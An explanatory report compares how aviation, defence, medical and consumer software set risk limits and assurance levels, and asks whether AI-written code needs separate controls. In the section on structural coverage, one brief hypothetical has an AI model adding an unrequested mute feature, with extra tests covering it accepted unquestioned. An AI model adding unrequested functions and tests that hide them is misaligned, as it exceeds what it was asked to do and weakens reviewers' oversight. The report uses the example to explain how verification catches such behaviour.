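# Risk Tolerance Across Software Sectors and the Safe Use of AI-Written Code

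## Risk tolerance, authorship and the path of a software change

AI-written code is source code that an AI model produced, whether or not a person later edited or reviewed it. It makes up a large and growing part of ordinary software, and the people responsible for that software disagree about how to control it. Some want rules specific to AI-written code, up to a ban. Others want the strictness of checks to depend on how much damage the program could do, regardless of who or what wrote the change. Under this approach, an AI model's edit to flight-control software would need long scrutiny, while the same model's edit to a photo-sharing app could be released the same afternoon.

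The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, come close to holding that the same controls should apply to everyone. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires AI tools to follow the standard kernel development process. The person who submits the code must review all of it, certify its legal origin and take full responsibility for it. Authorship still matters, however. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers do not welcome purely machine-generated submissions, and they expect contributors to disclose AI help in an "Assisted-by" tag. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, a patch to the same guidance, reduced the tag to a record that a language model was involved, arguing that naming the model advertised its vendor and told maintainers little. QEMU, an open-source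 hardware emulator, was stricter and adopted a near-total ban on contributions from language models.

Both sides can cite two failures from the same week in November 2026. Microsoft's cloud office services went down worldwide for about a day on the 12th, and on the 13th the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped every departing flight in the country for more than four hours. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked either failure to AI. In each case a routine change caused a problem that the existing safeguards neither detected nor contained, which is what one would expect if the safeguards matter more than the author. But Roda also warns that AI tools can generate or apply changes faster than people can check and understand the results. This is the better argument for separate rules, because it holds even if AI code is no worse than people's, as long as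 AI authorship weakens the checks, for example by sending reviewers more than they can read. The same controls would then give less protection against faults in AI-written changes.

### Two limits on risk

Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Risk tolerance is how likely a harm of a given severity can be before a sector, regulator or firm refuses the software.

Civil aviation has written limits on risk. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular, describes one accepted way for manufacturers of large airliners to comply with the US rule on system safety. The manufacturer lists the aircraft's possible failure conditions, which are conditions caused by one or more failures or errors that affect the aircraft or the people in or near it. It then classifies each condition by its effects, and the class determines the highest acceptable probability of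 that condition.

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
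| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

A billion flight hours is some 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft, so the figure is easier to understand for a fleet. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they log 90 million hours in total, and a catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit has roughly a 9% chance of occurring among them. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of an "extremely improbable" condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the entire operational life of all airplanes of the type.

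According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the safety objective became fewer than one. A typical large aircraft was assumed, as a round number, to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed a hundredth of that rate, which gives the figure of one in a billion. The FAA also requires that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure can lead to catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer can show that failure to be.

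Firms that run consumer services usually choose their own limits. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's book on running reliable services, expresses risk tolerance for most services as an acceptable amount of unplanned downtime. A service with a 99.9% availability target may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, the same figure that a speaker gives in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives (Google)*. Engineers call this allowance the error budget. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* (site reliability engineering) defines it as one minus the availability target and lets a team use it for anything, including the risk of launching new features quickly.

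Google treats a service's availability target as a maximum as well as a minimum. A user whose phone is 99% reliable cannot tell 99.99% availability from 99.999%, and the engineers who would add the extra nine could be building features instead. In the chapter's example, a service brings in $1 million and every request is worth the same. Raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.09% to revenue, or $900, so the firm should not make the improvement if it costs more than that. An aircraft manufacturer cannot make this trade-off for a catastrophic failure condition, because the limit stays the same whatever it costs to meet.

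Aviation's limit of one in a billion is the chance per hour that a deadly event happens, while consumer software's limit of one in a thousand is the share of time a service may be unavailable, so comparing them doesn't show that aviation is a million times stricter. Tolerance also varies within each sector because it depends on the particular harm, and sectors differ mainly because their worst harms differ. The FAA sets no probability limit for the failure of a passenger entertainment system, provided the failure cannot affect the safety of the aircraft. In an application that stores contacts, Google's engineers would fix a fault that sometimes stops profile pictures from loading while the service runs, but they consider it appropriate to take the whole service down if one user's private contacts appear on another user's screen.

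### One change from requirement to monitoring

A hypothetical change to a clinic's booking system would send appointment reminders in each patient's time zone. It begins as a requirement, a statement of what the software must do. A vague requirement can mislead any author, but a programmer who has worked with the clinic may remember that half the patients never filled in their address, and ask when to send their reminders. A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs commands and may act on live systems. It has that information only if someone supplies it or the agent can find it in the files.

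Next, a person or an AI writes the code. The author's effect is most obvious at this step, because authors differ in how many mistakes they make and how many changes they can produce in a day. The finished edit usually becomes a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the main version of the program.

In review, another person reads the pull request and accepts it, rejects it or asks for corrections. The reviewer of the reminder change might ask why the code treats a missing time zone as London time. A programmer who wrote the line can answer, but one who forwarded a model's output may not be able to. The reviewer's task also tends to be larger when an agent started the pull request. In GitHub's data, about 87% of these pull requests touch several files, against 79% of the rest. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 300 million work events,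 including coding activity and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. The extra revisions mean that reviewers were still finding things to correct, but they can't be used to measure how much the reviewers missed.

Automated tests run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test for a patient in Lisbon passes or fails regardless of who wrote the code. But authorship matters if the agent that misread the requirement also wrote the test, because both may then contain the same error.

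Approval is a decision by someone with the authority to accept a change, and it determines who is responsible for the result. The Linux kernel documentation forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution, because only a human can legally certify it. An approver in another organisation may never learn that an AI wrote the code.

The clinic's supplier can switch on the new reminders for 1% of patients, watch for trouble and then widen the group. Engineers call this a staged rollout, and the small first group a canary. Once the change is live, the team monitors errors, complaints and other signs of failure so that it can return to the previous version if necessary. Who wrote the code makes little difference to either step. A reminder sent at three in the morning disturbs the patient just as much, and the team restores the old version in the same way. The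 later repair may take longer, however, if nobody on the team understands the code that failed.

### Code, agents and products

AI-written code follows that path and is ordinary software by the time it runs. The model that wrote the reminder feature takes no part in sending the reminders. The team can read the code, test it repeatedly and keep it unchanged until somebody approves another edit.

An agent that acts on live systems needs different controls from a tool that writes source code, although Roda's phrase about tools that "generate or apply changes" covers both. If the supplier gives an agent permission to change the booking system's settings or database directly, its commands may take effect without a pull request, a reviewer or a canary. A review of source code cannot catch a command that is not in the code, so the risk depends on what the agent has permission to do and on which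 safeguards apply before its commands affect patients.

A product that contains an AI model raises another problem, because some of its behaviour comes from the trained model and cannot be determined by reading the code. Aviation regulators are writing separate requirements for such products. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. They set general standards of assurance, human factors and ethics for AI that helps people or works alongside them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and the agency plans a second proposal to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. One system shown at its September conference helps a flight crew compare options when making a decision. That product would contain AI even if people had written all the surrounding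 code. A conventional flight-planning program does not become an AI product because a model wrote its source code, so EASA's proposal is not evidence that AI-written code needs separate rules.

### Expected harm

The best current count of AI-written changes comes from GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform. Coding agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of its pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual survey, *Octoverse* (2026), as reported in Rojas's *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026). This is a share of pull requests, not lines of code, and the true share is at least this high because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect. Nobody has measured the share of code across the whole industry, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), and the 75% in that title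 covers only Google.

The 110 million pull requests that agents opened in September were about six times their March total. Rough arithmetic on these numbers puts all pull requests at a little over 100 million in March and somewhere below 275 million in September. Agents' drafts therefore seem to have come on top of other changes instead of replacing them. That matters because the number of changes is itself part of the risk, as a simple model makes clear:

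*Expected harm = number of changes × chance that a change has a defect × share of defects missed × share of users exposed × harm at full exposure*

The product of the first three terms is the expected number of defects that escape into use. The values below are illustrative, not measured. For simplicity, we assume that each defective change has one defect.

| Illustrative case | Changes | Defective | Defects caught | Expected escapes |
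|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 5% | 90% | 0.5 |
| More changes, more of them defective | 200 | 8.5% | 90% | 1.7 |
| The same changes, better checks | 200 | 8.5% | 97% | 0.51 |
| The same changes, weaker checks | 200 | 8.5% | 80% | 3.4 |

Doubling the number of changes and raising the defect rate from 5% to 8.5% more than triples the number of escaped defects. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 97% almost cancels that increase, because it cuts the share of defects missed from 10% to 3%. A staged rollout can have the same effect after release. If 1.7 defects escape but each reaches only 30% of users before the team withdraws it, the result is again equivalent to 0.51 defects reaching every user. The last term of the formula varies most between sectors. Half an escaped defect per hundred changes is tolerable when the typical defect misplaces a button, but not when it doubles a dose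 of medicine.

The claim that controls matter more than authorship is about the size of the terms. An AI author can raise the number of changes and the chance of a defect, but an organisation can offset both with better checks and narrower exposure. However, the first three rows of the table assume that the catch rate does not depend on the author. If reviewers skim because the queue is long, or if the checker makes the same errors as the author, the catch rate falls as the number of changes rises, and the organisation ends up in the fourth row. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and it matters more to the dispute than the defect rate of AI-written code does.

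Safety regulators would also object that the formula averages losses. A thousand faults that cost $100 each and a one-in-10,000 chance of a billion-dollar disaster both come to an expected $100,000. A web company might treat the two alike, but the FAA limits how likely each failure condition can be according to its severity, so a manufacturer cannot make up for an excessive chance of a crash by removing minor faults. Complex systems may have too many possible states to identify, let alone test, so the agency does not expect exhaustive testing. Instead, it asks for more rigorous development as the possible effects on the aircraft become more severe.

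## How possible harm sets the work required

The FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight hour suits parts that wear out, because engineers can count how often those parts fail. Software instead fails when some combination of inputs reaches a mistake that was there from the start, and no practical amount of testing can show that this will happen less than once in a billion hours. If failures come at random, 95% confidence in that figure would require running the program for about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340 years on a thousand computers at once.

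*MIL-STD-882E*, the US military's safety standard, says that reliability figures for software "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware", as quoted by LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools. Regulators therefore start from how bad a failure could be. That severity determines the software's assurance level, which sets how much work the developer must do. More work should leave fewer dangerous mistakes, but nobody can convert a level into a probability of failure.

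### Five levels in aviation

An aircraft manufacturer's safety engineers identify failure conditions by working out what would happen if each function, such as pitch control, stopped or malfunctioned. They then trace which software could cause or contribute to each condition. The worst condition linked to a piece of software determines its level, from A to E.

An aircraft's design can lower the level required of a component. If a catastrophe would happen only if two independent components both failed, industry guidelines let the manufacturer develop both to Level B, or one to Level A and the other to Level C.

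The level then determines which objectives apply from DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that the FAA and EASA accept. Each objective is a result the developer must demonstrate. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives the number of objectives at each level. *What is DO-178C?*, by the engineering software vendor Ansys, gives the number that need independence, meaning that someone other than the person who produced an item must check it. The typical systems come from an article in Aerospace Testing International.

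| Level | Worst failure condition | Typical system | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Flight controls | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | Brakes | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | Flight management | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | Maintenance data recorder | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | In-flight entertainment | 0 | 0 |

Published counts of the independent objectives differ. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for Levels A to D, three more than Ansys at each level, so the two vendors agree on how many each step up adds. Holloway and Graydon (2018), two NASA researchers who set out the standard's reasoning for the FAA in *Explicate '78*, list 13 independence requirements that Level B adds to Level C, which fits both series. The constant gap suggests that the vendors differ on how to count three objectives that apply at every level,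 perhaps the three on dealing with the certification authority.

The number of objectives rises most between Levels D and C, where the standard first requires checks on the source code itself. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B but requires independent checking for 12 more, so the two levels differ mainly in who does the checking. Level E software has no objectives, though Umer notes that the developer must still justify the classification to the authority.

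These numbers are a negotiated judgement, and nobody has derived from first principles that a flight-control program needs 71 objectives instead of 60 or 90. According to Holloway and Graydon, the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on why, and it agreed even less on why a given objective belongs at a given level.

### Severity and control in defence

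The US military also considers how much control the software has over the hazard. According to a presentation from the NDIA, the US defence industry's association, the safety team takes a hazard it has already identified, rates the worst accident that could follow, and then rates how far the software controls the hazard. The two ratings together give a criticality index from 1 to 5. This index determines the required analysis and testing, which the standard calls the level of rigor.

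Severity covers financial loss as well as injury. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, cause permanent total disability, or cost at least $10 million, so the loss of an empty drone can qualify. The matrix below follows another NDIA presentation and includes short descriptions of the five control categories.

| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
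|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing else can step in in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant and fault-tolerant: another person or system must complete the command | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: an operator uses the software's information to decide | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Autonomous" describes the software's authority, whether or not it uses machine learning. A ten-line timer that detonates a charge is autonomous if nobody can stop it. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* explains that programmes using AI must assess the hazards of AI and autonomy within the same process as other programmes.

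If the team completes the required work, it uses the results to reassess the risk of the original hazard. If the team doesn't finish the work, the standard assigns a risk level based on the index, and an official must decide whether to accept that risk. The titles below are those in use when the standard came out in 2012.

| Index | Required work | Risk level if the work is incomplete | Who may accept the risk |
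|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High | Component acquisition executive, the senior buying official of a military department |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious | Program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium | Program manager |
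| 4 | Safety testing | Low | Program manager |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers confirm that the software has no safety impact | None | Nobody needs to |

The same officials decide whether to accept any risk that remains after the work is done. For high and serious risks, a representative of the forces that will use the system must also formally agree. Risk tolerance in defence therefore depends partly on a named person's decision. The FAA publishes a limit that manufacturers must meet, whereas a military official may accept a high risk of a fatal accident because the alternative is to send troops out without the weapon. This flexibility is useful in war, but it also means that two officials could reach different decisions about identical software.

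### Three classes for medical software

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical-device software, has three safety classes. Under its 2015 amendment, the manufacturer determines the class by answering up to three questions, assuming throughout that the software will fail.

1. Could a failure contribute to a hazardous situation? If not, the software is Class A.
2. Would the risk still be unacceptable after counting the safeguards outside the software? If not, it is also Class A.
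3. Could the resulting harm be death or serious injury? If so, the software is Class C. If the worst outcome is a lesser injury, it is Class B.

Each higher class requires more work. Class B requires a documented architecture and checks on individual units of code, and Class C also requires a detailed design for every unit.

The second question lets manufacturers legitimately lower the class. A valve that physically limits the flow of a drug protects the patient whatever the software does, so the software behind it needs less scrutiny. Under the original 2006 text, only hardware safeguards could lower the class, and only by one class at a time. The amendment also allows a separate software system or a clinical procedure, such as a nurse's check, to count as a safeguard. These are less dependable than a valve, because a busy nurse may skip the check and a second program may contain the same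 mistake as the first.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is stricter in deciding how much software documentation a medical device manufacturer must submit. In its 2023 guidance, the FDA asks for the larger of two documentation packages if a software failure could probably cause death or serious injury, and the manufacturer must judge this before counting any safeguards. So the same pump software could be Class A under IEC 62304 and still need the FDA's larger package.

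The FDA is also considering how to rate devices that contain generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance or a proposed rule, and the comment period closed on October 19. Like EASA's proposal, the paper concerns AI inside the product, not AI-written code.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes a grid with two axes. One is how independently a function acts: it gives information, directs someone towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Among functions that only give information, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain warrants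 a trip to the emergency department ranks high. Among those that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA's grid resembles the military's matrix in combining severity with control, but its control axis is harder to apply because a chatbot's wording can shift from informing to instructing. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend". Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much scrutiny devices in each region of the grid would get, or how the grid relates to the FDA's existing Classes I to III for devices.

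### One conversion routine in four products

Suppose a programmer or an AI model writes a short routine that converts a number from one unit to another, and four products include it. The routine sometimes returns the original number unconverted, so all four products have the same defect.

| Product and conversion | Effect of the defect | Classification | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe app, ounces to grams | The recipe asks for 8 g of butter instead of 227 g | None | Whatever the firm chooses |
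| Infusion pump, pounds to kilograms | A 154-pound patient counts as 154 kg and gets 2.2 times the intended dose | IEC 62304 Class C | The full process, with a detailed design for every unit |
| Flight-control computer, knots to metres per second | The computer takes the airspeed to be almost twice its true value and moves the control surfaces too little | DO-178C Level A | 71 objectives, 30 with independence |
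| Fire-control system that aims and fires by itself, yards to metres | At 10,000 yards, the weapon aims 856 m too far | Criticality index 1 | Analysis from requirements down to code, and in-depth safety testing |

No safety regulator classifies the recipe app, so the firm sets its own standard. Some large firms do this formally, as Amazon does by sorting its systems into tiers. But the standard depends on what the app does. If the firm added a feature that calculated an insulin dose from the carbohydrates in a recipe, the app would probably become a medical device, even if the existing routine stayed the same.

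The pump's manufacturer might add a flow limiter and argue that this justifies a lower class. That holds only if the limiter stops the specific harm that the routine could cause. For example, if the pump reads a 44-pound child's weight as 44 kg instead of 20 kg, it delivers a dose that would be normal for a teenager, and a limiter set for adults would not stop it.

The same conversion could also supply the speed shown on the aircraft's passenger screens. There it would be Level E, provided that the entertainment system cannot interfere with the flight controls. Adding a second flight-control computer would not justify a lower level for the conversion routine if both computers ran it, because both would make the same mistake at the same time.

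The possible deaths are the same in each case, but the weapon's index depends on how much control people or safeguards have over firing. It stays at 1 if an independent safeguard has time to stop the shot. It falls to 2 if a gunner must complete the firing command, and to 3 if the software only displays a range that the gunner weighs with other information.

The FDA's grid would not apply to any of these routines, since each is ordinary code. It would become relevant if the pump's manufacturer replaced the routine with a generative model that read the patient's weight from a doctor's notes and proposed a dose. Innolitics lists unit conversion among the skills the FDA might have such devices tested on.

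Every result in the table depends on the product, the possible harm and the safeguards, regardless of who wrote the code. A routine from an AI model therefore starts in the same class as one from a senior engineer. Authorship matters only afterwards, for objectives that require independence, where the checker must not be the author.

This supports the view that harm should decide the amount of work, but less strongly than it may seem. The DO-178C committee finished in 2011, MIL-STD-882E followed in 2012, and the latest IEC 62304 amendment discussed here dates from 2015. Their drafters assumed human programmers, rather than considering AI authorship and rejecting it as a factor, so the work they attached to each level reflects the mistakes humans make.

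### Misclassification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The required work matches the possible harm only if the software is classified correctly. Holloway and Graydon stress that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to set the level, and that a program wrongly placed at Level D is more likely to contain critical errors that nobody catches. Its developers would have to meet 26 objectives instead of 71. Placing harmless software at too high a level wastes money.

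The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a wrong classification. Its flight-control function MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In its safety assessment, Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counteract the problem. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. The crews lost control, and 346 people died.

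If the classification had been catastrophic, the FAA's single-failure rule would have ruled out a version of MCAS that one faulty sensor could trigger, but a major classification allowed it. Better programming would not have helped, because the software did what its requirements specified. In January 2018, months before the first crash, Holloway and Graydon had made the general point that following DO-178C may just produce a correct implementation of bad requirements.

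There was evidence against the classification at the time. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result catastrophic. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume a response within four seconds. The committee also found that Boeing employees had noted in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. The cost of such extra work gives an organisation a reason to prefer a lower classification.

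Any scheme with sharp boundaries creates this incentive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that if a small difference in description brings a much larger regulatory burden, manufacturers may design around the boundary instead of the risk. The Chamber represents companies that would bear the burden, but its reasoning also fits MCAS. The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually with risk. But gradual scales are harder to apply consistently, and the Chamber itself complains that the FDA's grid gives manufacturers and reviewers no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis.

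Supporters of classification by harm can reply that people designed and programmed MCAS, so a rule about AI authorship would have changed nothing. The error was an assumption about pilots. Regulators can make such assumptions easier to challenge, as Congress told the FAA to do in 2020. The FAA's 2024 circular carries out that instruction by emphasising that manufacturers should clearly document certain failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. A reviewer who sees a documented response time of four seconds can ask for the simulator data. However, the circular is voluntary guidance, and it helps only if the manufacturer reports its data honestly and the reviewer has time to read them.

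The reply is convincing about the cause of the crashes, but who wrote the code still matters when its class is wrong. Level D includes no checks on source code, and the military requires safety analysis of the code only at index 1. If a dangerous function is put in a low class, its author may be the only one who examines the code closely. A programmer who knows the aircraft might notice that the function can do more damage than its class implies, and object. An AI model might also notice if it has the relevant information, but its warning helps only if someone reads it.

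Functions also change after engineers classify them. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees but kept the same classification. A coding agent that makes dozens of small edits a day could expand a function in the same way without any single edit looking important. The developer therefore needs to repeat the classification whenever a change gives the software more authority or removes a safeguard around it, and needs to do so more often when agents speed up the changes.

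## Testing and verification before approval

Once a developer knows how much work its software needs, it has to show that the software meets its requirements. Engineers call this verification and do it by review, analysis, testing or mathematical proof. Testing, the most familiar method, can supply most of the evidence for a consumer service but only a small part for software that could bring down an aircraft.

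### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a program fails at random, at a constant average rate of *r* failures per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is then e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. A tester who wants 99% confidence that the failure rate is below *r* must run the program for long enough that one failing at rate *r* would have only a 1% chance of passing:

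*e^(−rt) = 0.01, so rt = ln 100 ≈ 4.6 and t ≈ 4.6 ÷ r*

For 95% confidence the constant is 3.0 instead of 4.6, which gives the three billion hours mentioned earlier. The table applies the 99% constant to the four classes of failure condition for which the FAA sets a limit.

| Class with this limit | Failure rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one computer | On 1,000 computers |
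|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 6 months | 5 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 53 years | 19 days |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 46 million | 5,300 years | 5 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

Two papers from 1993 made this argument well known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that one copy of such a system would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years.

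A possible shortcut is to record how the failure rate falls as engineers fix each bug, then extrapolate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only even odds of lasting another 1,000. To expect a billion hours without failure, that person needs either a billion hours of testing or a strong prior reason to trust the program. They also cite data on several large systems, in which about a third of the faults caused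 an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A test team would almost certainly miss such a fault, but 5,000 customers running the program continuously would meet it about once a year.

Cheaper computing has since made it possible to simulate very long tests, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. But the result depends on whether the simulator behaves like the real system and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

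Failure-free test hours also count only for the version of the program that was tested. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software. To regain confidence by testing alone, the developer would have to start counting hours again after every edit. This is true whether a person or an AI writes the code, but if a coding agent edited the program every day, the count would stay near zero.

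Modest targets are much easier to test. A web firm can check directly from use whether it meets one, while an aircraft manufacturer could not verify its much stricter target that way in centuries. If the formula counts requests instead of hours, 4,600 correct responses in a row give 99% confidence that fewer than one request in 1,000 fails. A website that handles 100 requests a second receives that many in 46 seconds. The method is practical, provided that the traffic is typical and something checks that each response is right.

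This is why safety standards also require evidence about how the developer specified, wrote and checked the software. Predicting reliability from development data, such as how often engineers find defects, does not solve the problem either. DO-178C gives no guidance on such predictions because "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Littlewood and Strigini criticised the reliance on development evidence. They summarised the previous edition, DO-178B, as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove that the software met it, accepting some other, insufficient evidence. They admitted that some readers called this a caricature.

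### From requirement to tested program

Under DO-178C, the developer instead works through a chain of documents, checking each against the one before. A hypothetical cockpit horn that warns of a wheels-up landing can illustrate this process.

| Stage | Example | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Warn the crew if they are about to land with the landing gear up | Engineers responsible for the whole aircraft system check this |
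| High-level requirement | Sound the horn if the gear is not down and the height is below 500 feet, or if the crew press the test switch | It satisfies the system requirement and is accurate and consistent |
| Low-level requirement | Ten times a second, read the three inputs and decide whether to sound the horn | It satisfies the high-level requirement |
| Source code | The lines that read the inputs and switch the horn | They implement the low-level requirement and follow the project's coding rules |
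| Executable program | The machine code in the aircraft's computer | It passes tests based on both levels of requirements |

High-level requirements describe what the software does at its boundary with the rest of the system. Low-level requirements add enough detail to write the code directly from them, as the head of a certification firm explains in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*.

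The developer also records links between each requirement, the code that meets it and the tests that check it, a practice called traceability. Following the links in both directions reveals requirements that nobody implemented and code that nobody asked for.

Testers base their tests on the requirements. For the horn, a tester would choose ordinary cases, such as gear up at 300 feet, and awkward ones, such as exactly 500 feet or an impossible negative height. The tester works out the correct result from the requirement before running the program. If testers took the expected results from the code instead, those results would include any errors in the code, and the tests would pass.

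These steps can show only that the software matches its requirements. If the required 500 feet is too low to give the crew time to react, the horn will still pass every test.

### Structural coverage

After running the requirements-based tests, the developer measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. DO-178C has three grades of coverage, and the assurance level determines which apply.

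The program sounds the horn if *(A and B) or C* is true, where A is "the gear is not down", B is "the height is below 500 feet", and C is "the crew are pressing the test switch". Engineers call the whole expression a decision, and A, B and C its conditions.

| Test | A: gear not down | B: below 500 feet | C: test switch | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Horn sounds |
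| 2 | False | True | False | Silent |
| 3 | True | False | False | Silent |
| 4 | True | False | True | Horn sounds |

Statement coverage, which Levels A to C require, means every statement runs at least once during testing. Test 1 is enough to achieve this because it runs the statement that sounds the horn, but a program whose horn never stopped would also pass Test 1.

Decision coverage, required for Levels A and B, means that the whole expression is true in at least one test and false in at least one other. Tests 1 and 2 achieve this. A program that checked only condition A would still pass both tests, even though its horn would sound throughout the cruise.

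Only Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which adds that the tests must show each condition changing the result while the others stay fixed. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in condition A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The result changes in each pair, so the four tests achieve MC/DC. Test 3 also catches the program that checks only A.

Testing all eight combinations of three conditions is easy, but the number doubles with each added condition, and a few expressions in real avionics software have 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC can need as few as 37 tests. NASA's software handbook advises engineers to first try rewriting the requirement to avoid such complicated logic.

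Even full MC/DC can miss a simple mistake. Suppose the author misplaces the brackets and writes *A and (B or C)*. All four tests still pass, but the test switch now works only when the gear is up, so it does nothing when the crew try it on the ground. If test 4 had instead used gear down, height below 500 feet and the switch pressed, it would have exposed the mistake, and the four tests would still have achieved MC/DC. Two test sets with identical coverage can therefore differ in which mistakes they catch. A tester who thought about when crews use the switch would probably choose the better set.

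Coverage analysis shows which code the tests never reached. The developer then has to establish whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code should not be there. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, a Mobility Engineering Technology article by staff of the testing-tool vendor LDRA, gives the example of code that is left over from an abandoned approach and that no input can trigger. At Level A, the developer must also check any machine code that the compiler adds without a matching line of source code.

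This helps with AI-written code, since a model may add functions that nobody requested. If it gave the horn a mute feature, no requirement would mention muting, so no requirements-based test would try it, and the coverage report would show lines that the tests never ran. The developer loses this protection by asking the model for extra tests to cover those lines and accepting them without questioning why the feature exists.

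### Derived requirements

Suppose the horn's software gets the height from a radio altimeter, and no requirement covers what should happen if the readings stop. The code's author has to choose a behavior, such as using the last reading for two seconds, then treating the height as unknown and keeping the horn silent.

DO-178C calls such a choice a derived requirement, meaning a new requirement for behaviour beyond what the higher-level requirements specify. According to *Explicate '78: Uncovering the Implicit Assurance Case in DO-178C* (Holloway, 2015), many newcomers wrongly assume the term means a requirement derived from a higher-level one. Some members of the committee behind the standard tried to change the name but failed.

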